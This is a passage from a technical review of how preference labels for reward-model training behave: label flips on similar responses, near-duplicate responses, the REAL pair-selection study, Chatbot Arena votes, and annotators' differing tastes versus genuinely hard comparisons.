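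We cannot tell these cases apart from the labels alone. One set of values that fits the rectangle data gives A a value of 1 and both B and C a value of 0, with attention of 1.735 on A–B and 0.708 on A–C. Another gives A, B and C values of 2, 1 and 0, with attention of 1.735 on A–B, 0.354 on A–C and 0 on B–C. In the second set, B is larger than C but nobody can see the difference. We can rule this out only by measuring the rectangles.

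Overcoming low attention with more labels of the same kind also requires a lot of labeling. When βΔ is small, the number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better with a given reliability grows roughly in proportion to 1/(β²Δ²). If attention falls to a third, the pair needs about nine times as many labels.

Response times may help estimate how much two options differ, at least for simple judgements. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken for a single choice carried some information about the size of the difference, while the choice itself carried almost none. Comparing two essays takes much longer, and the reading time depends on their length as well as on how hard the choice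 is.

### Near-duplicate responses

The number of near-identical responses in a dataset also affects rewards. Procaccia and colleagues borrow the principle from voting theory that adding a copy of a candidate should not change who wins. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one hardly changes any reward. They assume that each annotator values nearly identical responses nearly equally, and that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair to determine the true choice probabilities.

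Standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test even with exact copies. In a counterexample, three groups of annotators, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, rank responses a, b and c differently. Overall, people choose a over b 64% of the time, b over c 64% and c over a 55%. Response a has the highest average win rate and gets the highest reward.

Adding a copy of c to the dataset gives response b another opponent that it usually beats and response a another that it usually loses to. As a result, b ranks above a in the new fit, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

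The groups' differing tastes cause the reversal in this example, but copies also change the fitted scores in the rectangle data, where there is a right answer. If we add an exact copy of B and people compare all six pairs equally often, the score of A rises from 1.29 to 1.39 and that of C falls from 0.27 to 0.20, with B still at 0.

As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, so two near-copies share roughly the weight that one would have alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones.

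They also tried it on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o-mini to write the answers and simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under standard training, but the averages barely changed under the weighted method. They chose this single prompt to show the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how common near-copies are in real datasets.

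The weights correct for the number of near-copies but not for the difficulty of comparing them. Under the weighted method, the rewards have the same order as the weighted average win rates. B and C each win half of their comparisons with each other, but C wins more often against A than B does, so C ranks above B for any positive weights on the three rectangles.

### When the order survives

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need accurate gaps. If it ranks every pair of responses correctly, it identifies the same best response as the true reward, even if its predicted choice probabilities are wrong. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect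 ranking is always optimal for that method. In the rectangle example, best-of-three would pick A in every row of the table of pairs.

If the gap-only hypothesis holds and the data contain equal numbers of every comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit puts the responses in the right order. The better of two responses does at least as well against every third response, so its average win rate cannot be lower. Using the wrong curve to turn gaps into probabilities would distort the rewards but not change their order. Multiplying all the log-odds by the same positive number also preserves the order, because it multiplies all the rewards by that number.

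When difficulty varies between pairs, the fit can get the order wrong even if most people choose correctly in every comparison. Xing gives an example in which A is the best response, B the second best and C the worst. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%, so the fit ranks B first.

This could happen with responses about the Moon landing. Suppose A is an excellent story that people find hard to compare with a timeline, B is a decent timeline, and C is the same timeline with an obvious error. B gets a high reward because people usually prefer it to C, and best-of-three sampling returns B instead of A. The reversal remains even if A's share against C rises to 62%, which makes the choices satisfy moderate transitivity, so it does not depend on erratic preferences.

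According to Pukdee and colleagues, the fit orders a pair correctly if the error in the fitted gap is smaller than the true gap. Close pairs are therefore the easiest to misorder, and for B and C, whose true gap is zero, any error creates a false ranking.

Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee that assumes annotators' accuracy depends only on the size of the quality gap, which is not true of the rectangle data. The guarantee also requires a model that agrees with more than 85% of the labels, but no ranking can agree with more than 67% when the three rectangle comparisons appear in equal numbers.

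Sun and colleagues' experiments build in the same assumption. They took the true values from existing reward models and simulated annotators who chose the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where β now stands for the annotator's skill. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models and simpler classifiers that predict from a response alone whether it won its comparison, and used each model to pick the best of 500 responses. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers lost less performance as errors increased.

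In another test, Sun and colleagues built pairs from the two middle-ranked responses out of ten to the same prompt. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the chosen responses. The paired responses, which Sun and colleagues call similar, have similar scores but may differ widely in content. The result therefore shows that small quality gaps make labels less useful, but it doesn't show that similar content has the same effect.

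### When the size of gaps matters

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward gaps as well as their order. Let λ be the weight of the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. At the optimum of reward minus penalty, a gap between two responses multiplies the starting odds of producing the higher-reward one instead of the other by e^(gap/λ). With λ = 0.1, the false gap of 0.265 between B and C multiplies the odds of C over B by about 14. If annotators never compared B with C, the factor is nearly 29,000. Flips shrink the gaps. A true gap of 1 should multiply the odds by about 22,000, but with 30% flips the fitted gap of 0.37 multiplies them by only about 42.

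Gap sizes also affect training speed. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on training time doubles when the variance of these scores falls by a factor of eight.

They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model as the true reward. One of the reward models they used to train it kept the true ranking exactly but had much smaller gaps between most responses. Its rewards had a variance of 0.11, and it ranked 100% of the language model's own responses correctly. Five others, trained on preference labels, had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and accuracies from 59% to 66%. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate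 ones. High variance didn't guarantee good results either, because longer training with an inaccurate reward model could eventually lower the true reward.

Before training, Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on the same scale, so multiplying every reward by a constant would not have helped. Rescaling would also not correct for label flips concentrated on similar pairs. A language model's answers to one prompt are often alike, and if flips have shrunk the reward gaps between them, rescaling would widen those gaps only by the same factor as the gaps between dissimilar answers.

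## Label agreement on similar and dissimilar chatbot responses

In REAL, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people label similar chatbot responses less reliably. A language model can easily write many responses to a prompt, but people can label only some of the possible pairs, so developers have to choose which ones. Similar pairs might teach a model finer distinctions, but annotators might mislabel them more often. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the labelling errors outweigh the benefit, so developers should choose dissimilar pairs.

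### How REAL selects pairs

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with about 42,000 pairs of responses labelled for harmlessness and 44,000 for helpfulness. Each pair has one recorded winner. They sorted the pairs by the cosine similarity of their response embeddings and split the list in half. They then used DPO to train three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters (Phi-1.5, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B) on the similar half, the dissimilar half or a random half.

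The two halves contain different prompts, which could themselves affect training. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on SHP-2, a collection of Reddit posts and comments with vote counts. Most posts had three comments after filtering, so they could pick the most similar pair, the least similar pair or a random pair for the same post.

They also tried sorting the comments into two clusters and picking the comment nearest the centre of each. With three comments, the two most alike normally form one cluster and the third forms the other, so this method avoids choosing the most similar pair.

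To check the HH-RLHF labels, Zhang and colleagues drew 200 pairs from each subset and asked GPT-4 to pick the better response in each pair. GPT-4 matched the original labels less often on the similar half than on the random or dissimilar pairs, though the paper plots the rates without giving exact figures. The researchers inferred that the similar half contains more wrong labels, and noted that the developers of Llama 3 also filtered out similar responses.

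### Why GPT-4 might disagree more on similar pairs

GPT-4 may have made more of the mistakes itself. Suppose the human labels are right 80% of the time in both halves, while GPT-4 is right 90% of the time on dissimilar pairs and 70% on similar ones. If their errors are independent, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

- Dissimilar pairs: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%
- Similar pairs: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

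Agreement falls by 12 percentage points although the human labels are equally good in both halves.

Even if GPT-4 judged exactly like another human annotator, agreement could be lower on similar pairs because their quality gaps are smaller. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two annotators agree 79% of the time when the gap is 2 and 53% when it is 0.5, regardless of how similar the responses are. REAL does not vary similarity while holding the quality gap fixed, so it cannot rule out that smaller gaps alone explain the lower agreement.

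Similar pairs probably have smaller quality gaps. On the blog ljvmiranda921, L. J. V. Miranda measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the embeddings of the top-ranked response to a prompt and lower-ranked ones. Lower-ranked responses tended to be further from the top one, with a correlation between rank and distance of 0.78 for summaries, 0.78 for Reddit answers and 0.82 for chatbot responses. For the summaries and Reddit answers, Miranda had to derive the rankings from pairwise matchups using Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. Distance correlated less strongly with the ratings themselves, at −0.53 for summaries and −0.46 for Reddit answers.

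A method that selects dissimilar pairs will therefore also tend to select pairs with larger quality gaps. But Miranda's rankings come from preferences, not from an independent measure of quality. If annotators often confuse near-copies, those responses will also end up close together in the ranking, so label flips could account for part of the correlation.

### What the DPO margins measure

DPO gives each response an implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely the model is to write that response after DPO training than before. The margin is the average implicit reward of the preferred responses in the test pairs minus that of the rejected ones. The margins on SHP-2 were as follows.

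| Pairs used for training | Phi-1.5 | Pythia-2.8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.78 | 1.88 | 2.85 |
| Random | 1.18 | 2.23 | 3.18 |
| Least similar | 1.22 | 2.33 | 3.28 |
| Cluster centres | 1.41 | 2.54 | 3.65 |

Training on the most similar pairs gave the smallest margins, but training on the least similar pairs improved on random selection by less than 5%. The cluster method did best, although its pairs were on average more alike than the least similar ones. This suggests that label errors are not the only reason similarity matters, because otherwise the least similar pairs should have done best.

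The SHP-2 labels also come from votes on individual comments. Zhang and colleagues treated the higher-scoring comment as preferred and dropped pairs whose scores differed by a factor of less than 1.5. No annotator had to choose between the two comments, so the small margins cannot be due to annotators struggling to tell near-copies apart in a direct comparison.

Training on pairs of less similar responses can produce larger reward margins even when the labels are no more accurate. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, but when the two share much of their wording, the updates for each partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues observed that training on similar pairs left both responses with higher rewards and a smaller difference between those rewards.

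The quality gap between paired responses can also affect training. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built DPO training pairs from responses that a language model had scored from 0 to 9. Moderate gaps of 2 or 3 points worked best. *AIR* did not measure similarity, but its result suggests that REAL could improve training by changing the typical quality gap, even if every label were correct.

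Zhang and colleagues also based their claim that REAL saves 28% to 65% of labels on margins. On HH-RLHF, margins grew faster for models trained on the dissimilar half than for models trained on the random half. The figure therefore describes how many fewer labels a model needs to reach a given margin, which may differ from how many fewer it needs to write equally good answers.

### Win rates on 100 prompts

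Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those from the same models before DPO. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the DPO-trained model won.

| Half of HH-RLHF used | Harmlessness: Phi | Pythia | Llama 2 | Helpfulness: Phi | Pythia | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 53 | 65 | 66 | 72 | 66 | 78 |
| Random | 54 | 64 | 67 | 71 | 71 | 76 |
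| Dissimilar | 55 | 69 | 72 | 76 | 72 | 80 |

The dissimilar half did best in all six columns. But the similar half beat the random half in three columns and lost to it in the other three, so the win rates don't show that training on similar pairs is worse than training on random ones.

Each win rate was measured on 100 prompts. The paper gives standard errors of 0.042 to 0.045, which imply a 90% margin of error of about 0.07 (1.645 standard errors). It reports a margin of 0.0074, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. With a margin of 0.07, a measured win rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate of about 65% to 79%.

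The dissimilar half leads by at most 6 percentage points, which is too small for any single column to establish a difference. Six results in the same direction are better evidence, but they are not independent because the three models share training data and test prompts. The results on SHP-2 were less favourable to dissimilar pairs. The cluster method had the highest win rate there, but the model trained on the least similar pairs had the highest loss rate.

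### Repeated human judgements

Researchers can measure human consistency more directly by asking people to judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer used stored information about the participant. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

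| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Someone who picks one answer 80% of the time would match their own earlier choice 68% of the time. The study counted a second answer of "about the same" as a mismatch, so a participant who sometimes gave that answer and otherwise guessed would match less than half the time.

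People seem less consistent when they see a smaller difference in quality, as the gap-only hypothesis predicts. But with only 75 judgements, the 15-percentage-point difference between the two rates has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points, even if we treat the judgements as independent.

The study also provides little evidence about similarity, because the participants' inconsistency arose on pairs chosen for their differences. For each participant, a language model had screened 100 pairs and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences based on the stored information.

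Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, did group human judgements by similarity. Two language models each wrote several summaries of a news article or a dialogue, and a rater compared five pairs, each with one summary from either model. The researchers called the five ratings inconsistent if the rater preferred one model in some pairs and the other model in others. They also calculated how easy the two models' summaries were to tell apart:

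separability = (similarity within the more uniform model's summaries) − (similarity between the two models' summaries).

Three raters judged each of 200 texts, giving 600 sets of ratings. Most sets were inconsistent when separability was below 0.2, but fewer than half were when it was around 0.4.

However, the rater saw five different pairs, so switching preference from one model to the other could be correct if the better summary did not always come from the same model. Differences in quality probably mattered as well, since ratings of GPT-3.5 against FLAN-T5-XXL, two models with different capabilities, were more consistent than the other ratings even when separability was low.

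An earlier result has the same confound. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries sampled from one model, and about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person. The second kind of pair probably differs more in both content and quality. When the researchers discussed the comparison with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have revealed details that one of them had missed, but it may also have persuaded someone to change a reasonable opinion.

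*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that annotators agreed more when comparing three systems of clearly different quality than when comparing six systems, several of which were close in quality.

Several public datasets have enough labels per pair to test whether similarity affects agreement. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is less suitable because it collected three to five labels per pair but kept only the three that agreed most. Nobody appears to have published how human agreement on these datasets varies with response similarity when the quality gap is held fixed.

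### Votes between related models

The largest human study of similarity, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), found an effect opposite to REAL's. It analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models in Chatbot Arena. Related models tend to write similar answers, so the study tested whether votes between them were more lopsided than their scores implied. It set the log-odds of a vote equal to the score gap times a factor k, which corresponds to β in Xing's model and is 1 for unrelated models. A k above 1 means that the same score gap produces more lopsided votes. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

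| Relation between the models | k without ties | k with ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.06 |

Voters also declared ties more often between versions of one model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). Similarity could have both effects, with some voters seeing no difference and the rest finding it easy to choose. Many reward-model datasets have no tie option, so annotators who see no difference must guess. Counting each tie as half a win approximates this guessing and lowers k, but k stays above 1.

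A smaller 2025 release includes the text of the answers. In that data, k rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording and by 7% for similarity in meaning, which Bakshi and colleagues measured with embeddings. The wording effect fell to 8% after they controlled for differences in length and in the models' scores. In the 2024 votes, similarity in formatting predicted k best, and similarity in meaning again predicted it less well than similarity in wording. An embedding cosine like the one in REAL may therefore miss much of the similarity that affects people's choices.

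As in Xing's test, the scores rate whole models rather than individual answers. Suppose one model is better than a related model by 0.5 on every prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins 62% of the votes. If two unrelated models have the same average gap, but the first is better by 2.5 on half the prompts and worse by 1.5 on the other half, the first wins only 55%, even though similarity has no effect on how well people judge any pair. When Bakshi and colleagues allowed the scores to vary across 20 topics, k stayed above 1, but the gap between two models can still vary across prompts within a topic.

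Data from PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers shown together, provide some support for the correlated-error explanation. After adjusting for each model's average rating, the correlation between ratings of two versions of one model was 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Errors shared between similar answers would produce this pattern, but so would real strengths and weaknesses that related models share on a prompt.

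MultiPref pairs six models in every combination, which avoids another possible bias from letting a website choose the matchups. Only one pair consists of models that differ just in size. For that pair, k was 1.47 (95% interval 0.83 to 2.37), so there are too few data to confirm the effect.

### Similarity between individual summaries

Bakshi and colleagues came closest to holding the quality gap fixed. They reanalyzed OpenAI's summarization data, using 177,467 comparisons of summaries of 21,462 texts. A summary can appear in several comparisons, so they could estimate the quality of each summary as well as the average quality of its source. They then tested whether people's choices between two summaries were more or less lopsided than the estimated quality gap implied.

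Among model-written summaries, k fell by about 7% for each standard deviation increase in cosine similarity. The label-flip hypothesis predicts a decrease. Labelers also reported less confidence when comparing two summaries from the same model than expected from the estimated gap.

Other results from the same data suggest the opposite or show no clear effect. For two summaries from the same model, k was 1.17 overall. When Bakshi and colleagues fitted the training and validation data separately, k was 1.02 and 1.08, and both intervals included 1. They consider the test inconclusive.

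The estimated quality of each summary also comes from the preference labels, so it doesn't reflect errors that labelers always overlook. None of these human studies measures the quality gap independently of people's preferences.

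## Whether disagreement reflects differing tastes or hard comparisons

When annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, developers usually assume that some annotators made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* examined this assumption using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several labels for each pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, and its annotators could call a tie. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and its annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, so a preference in this dataset is the difference between two scores.

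The researchers counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different responses, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split. The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

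| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
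| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53. Underspecified prompts also caused disagreement. Given "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself and the other showed a command prompt. The researchers concluded that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' errors.

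The researchers inferred these causes from the responses, not from the annotators' own reasons. A difference in length might divide annotators into those who firmly prefer detail and those who firmly prefer brevity, or it might leave each annotator unsure which is better. Split votes are also common among annotators with the same tastes. If four annotators each independently pick the better response 88% of the time, about 40% of pairs will have at least one dissenter.

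### How Bradley–Terry models score split pairs

The researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, using either the majority label or every individual label. On 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, they measured the probability the model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
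|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator preferred the response that the majority rejected | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed. A model that reproduced the annotators' votes would give each response in an evenly split pair a probability of about 50%.

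The researchers also tested whether a small reward gap could identify split pairs, on which annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen split pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Random guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2, so their reward gaps were, if anything, slightly larger on the split pairs.

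The Bradley–Terry formula does not require this, but the network has to score new pairs using what it learned from others. If most annotators like longer answers, it may learn to reward length and then favour the longer answer even when annotators disagree about length. Training on all the labels narrowed the gaps for both kinds of pair in the table but did not help the models recognise split pairs.

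A language model acting as judge also named a winner about as often when annotators split (74% of such MultiPref pairs) as when they largely agreed (73%). This weakens REAL's evidence for labelling errors a little further, because GPT-4 can disagree with the recorded label on a pair that divides annotators without the label being wrong.

### How differing tastes can imitate an effect of similarity

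Two answers of different kinds can divide annotators who each hold a firm view. Low agreement on dissimilar pairs therefore need not be noise.

Suppose annotators compare two timelines of the Moon landing and a story about it. Everyone values the first timeline 1 point above the second. Half the annotators like timelines and value the first one 4 points above the story, while the other half like stories and value it 2 points below the story. On average, annotators therefore also value the first timeline 1 point above the story. Every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same amount of noise in every comparison.

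The first timeline beats the second in σ(1) = 73% of labels. Against the story it wins

½σ(4) + ½σ(−2) = 55%.

The fitted reward gap falls from 1 to 0.20, even though all the comparisons were equally hard. A researcher who knew the average quality gaps would find more agreement on the similar pair and might take this as evidence that similar responses are easier to compare.

The same thing could happen in Chatbot Arena. Voters who differ over one lab's style will split when they compare its model with another lab's, but that taste matters less when they compare two of the lab's own models. Votes between related models would then be more lopsided than the models' scores imply, as Bakshi and colleagues found. Differing tastes can also hide label flips, because they lower agreement on dissimilar pairs while flips lower it on similar ones.

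### Testing pooled votes for differing tastes

A 60% vote for one response can occur because every voter is unsure which is better, or because two groups of voters have fixed, opposite preferences. Si worked out which patterns of pooled votes are possible when people differ in taste but each person satisfies the gap-only hypothesis.

In one experiment, 31 people chose between snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. Strong transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%. The two chocolate snacks might be easier to compare with each other than with Fruit Snacks, but the following population would produce the same votes even though each person always makes the same choice from any given pair.

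| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

For three options, the test is a single condition on the shares around the loop:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Suppose someone ranks A above B above C. Strong transitivity makes P(A over C) at least as large as both P(A over B) and P(B over C). Since P(C over A) is 1 − P(A over C), the sum P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) is at most 1 plus the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C), and so at most 2. The sum is at least 1 because P(A over B) and P(B over C) are each at least one half. The same argument works for every other ranking, and averaging over people keeps the sum between 1 and 2.

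The snack shares add up to 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, which satisfies the condition. Now suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, so differing tastes alone cannot explain the votes. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at most 10% could put B above A and at most 10% could put C above B. At least 80% would then rank A above B above C, so A would beat C at least 80% of the time.

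A single person could produce this pattern if A and C were especially hard to compare, but that difficulty could not behave like a distance, because the pattern also violates moderate transitivity. Si shows that with up to five options, the moderate utility model and the gap-only hypothesis allow exactly the same pooled votes once differences in taste are added to each. So if votes on five or fewer options fit the moderate utility model, differing tastes could also explain them. The rectangle proportions add up to 1.68 and also pass the test, although taste cannot explain errors about area.

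Differing tastes can also produce cycles of preference, which hard comparisons cannot produce because no single ranking fits them. In the same experiment, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's and Reese's beat M&M's, each with 58% of the vote.

### Snacks and distorted images

Si applied the test to all the snack data, which covered every pair of 17 snacks, and to an image experiment. In that experiment, people saw two versions of a picture, usually both distorted, and chose the one closer to the original. There were 4,800 pairs with 40 answers each. The table shows how often sets of three or five options violated each condition.

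| Data | Strong transitivity | Moderate transitivity | Weak transitivity | Differing tastes, gap-only hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, sets of three | 41.8% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Snacks, sets of five | 99.0% | 57.7% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Images, sets of three | 29.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Images, sets of five | 92.6% | 24.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

Differing tastes (or, for the images, differing perceptions) account for nearly all the votes. A model can fit well because it allows almost anything, so Si also calculated how much random data would fit each one. For sets of five, 4.8% of possible voting patterns fit the model with differing tastes, and 11.7% fit weak transitivity. The model with differing tastes fits the real data better even though it is stricter. Moderate transitivity is stricter still, at 0.5%, which may partly explain its higher violation rate.

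The violation rates also include even the smallest violations of transitivity. With 31 people, the standard error of a share near one half is about 9 percentage points, so chance alone would cause some violations.

Another task in the snack experiment gives better evidence of differing tastes. The same 31 people said, ten times for each snack, whether they preferred it to a 3 Musketeers bar. Of the 31, 26 never changed their answer about Fruit Snacks or about M&M's. Nine of those 26 preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six had the opposite preferences.

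Si's results undermine the common inference that violations of strong transitivity in pooled votes mean some pairs are harder to compare. They do not affect the evidence from tasks with a right answer, or Shubatt and Yang's findings that people changed their own answers more often on some problems than on others. The good fit also does not prove that all the snacks were equally easy to compare, because people can differ in taste and also find some choices hard. Neither experiment used text.

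The cause of disagreement matters for reward models even though the Bradley–Terry fit is the same either way. If annotators disagree because the comparison is hard, clearer presentation or more time might reveal a larger gap between the responses. If they fall into two groups with different tastes, more careful labelling won't remove the split, and no single reward can describe what both groups want.

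### What repeated labels can show

Asking the same people to label the same pairs again would distinguish stable disagreement between people from individuals changing their answers. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-option votes cannot distinguish the two, however many are collected. They code a vote as +1 for one response and −1 for the other. Let m be one person's average vote over many repetitions, μ the average of m over everyone, and τ the variance of m between people.

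One person's two votes match with probability (1 + m²)/2, while votes from two different people match with probability (1 + μ²)/2. Averaging over people gives

(rate of matching oneself) − (rate of matching someone else) = τ/2.

In the 60% example, two different people match 52% of the time whichever explanation is true. If everyone wavers, people also match their own earlier votes 52% of the time, so τ is 0. If there are two camps, people match their own earlier votes 100% of the time, so τ is 0.96.

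The formula also holds for averages over many pairs, so researchers could compare similar and dissimilar pairs without collecting dozens of repeats for each pair. If differing tastes explain low agreement on dissimilar pairs, people should disagree with each other but make the same choice when they see a pair again. If those pairs are hard to compare, people should also contradict their own earlier choices more often.

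The proof assumes that a person's two votes are independent once their preferences are fixed. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will appear to have a firmer preference than they do. The formula also needs several people to label the same pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the 68% rate at which participants matched their own earlier votes can't be compared with how often they matched each other's.

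Even without repeated labels, annotator identifiers would let researchers check whether people who choose the shorter answer to one prompt also choose shorter answers to others. The public version of the image data has no identifiers, so Si could not check whether individuals were consistent.

Repeated votes cannot show whether someone wavers between two responses or has no preference and guesses. Saravanan and colleagues show that researchers can measure how often people have no preference by letting them decline to choose. They tested their results only on synthetic data.

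People may often find both responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had approval from two or more participants. Chua and colleagues attribute this to different cultural and historical perspectives. For example, Malaysia's independence can mean Malaya's in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963. However, participants approved 65% of all the responses, and if their judgements were independent at that rate, about 80% of prompts would show the same result even without differences in perspective.

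### Does the question measure a preference?

The labelling format can also change which pairs people disagree about. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in two formats. The students rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two responses directly. Two students labelled each pair in both formats.

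| Labels compared | Same preference, including ties | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, direct comparison | 59% | 0.40 |
| Two students, preference calculated from ratings | 54% | 0.38 |
| One student, direct comparison against own ratings | 60% | 0.50 |

Students agreed with themselves across formats only slightly more than they agreed with each other. Changing the format could have changed their answers, so this small gap may not mean that stable tastes explain little of the disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues' formula applies only when people answer the same question both times.

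Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements in one format had large disagreements in the other. They concluded that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. If so, a fixed distance between two responses cannot fully describe how hard they are to compare. But with two students per pair, chance strongly affects which pairs look ambiguous, because a pair on which two students would disagree half the time will look clear the rest of the time.

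Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should establish whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on and form some preferences only when asked. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

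Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% of these cases to people having no real preference and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. These percentages describe only the inconsistent ratings, and they inferred the causes largely from the content. PRISM participants rated answers shown alongside others, so a rating could change with the alternatives even if the person's ranking of the answers did not.

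In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results instead of averaging out. The scale could explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

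They also point out that repeated labels cannot reveal when annotators interpret the instructions differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can repeat their own answers every time, so Saravanan and colleagues' formula would count their disagreement as stable, even though the two might agree if the instructions defined the word.

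## Simulated teachers who err on similar pairs

In a simulated robot task, unlike in studies of human labels, the reward function gives researchers the true value of every movement, so they can flip labels on purpose and measure the harm. Li and colleagues did this with simulated teachers that make more mistakes when two movements are alike. They assumed the label-flip hypothesis and tested its consequences, so their results don't show whether people really make such mistakes.

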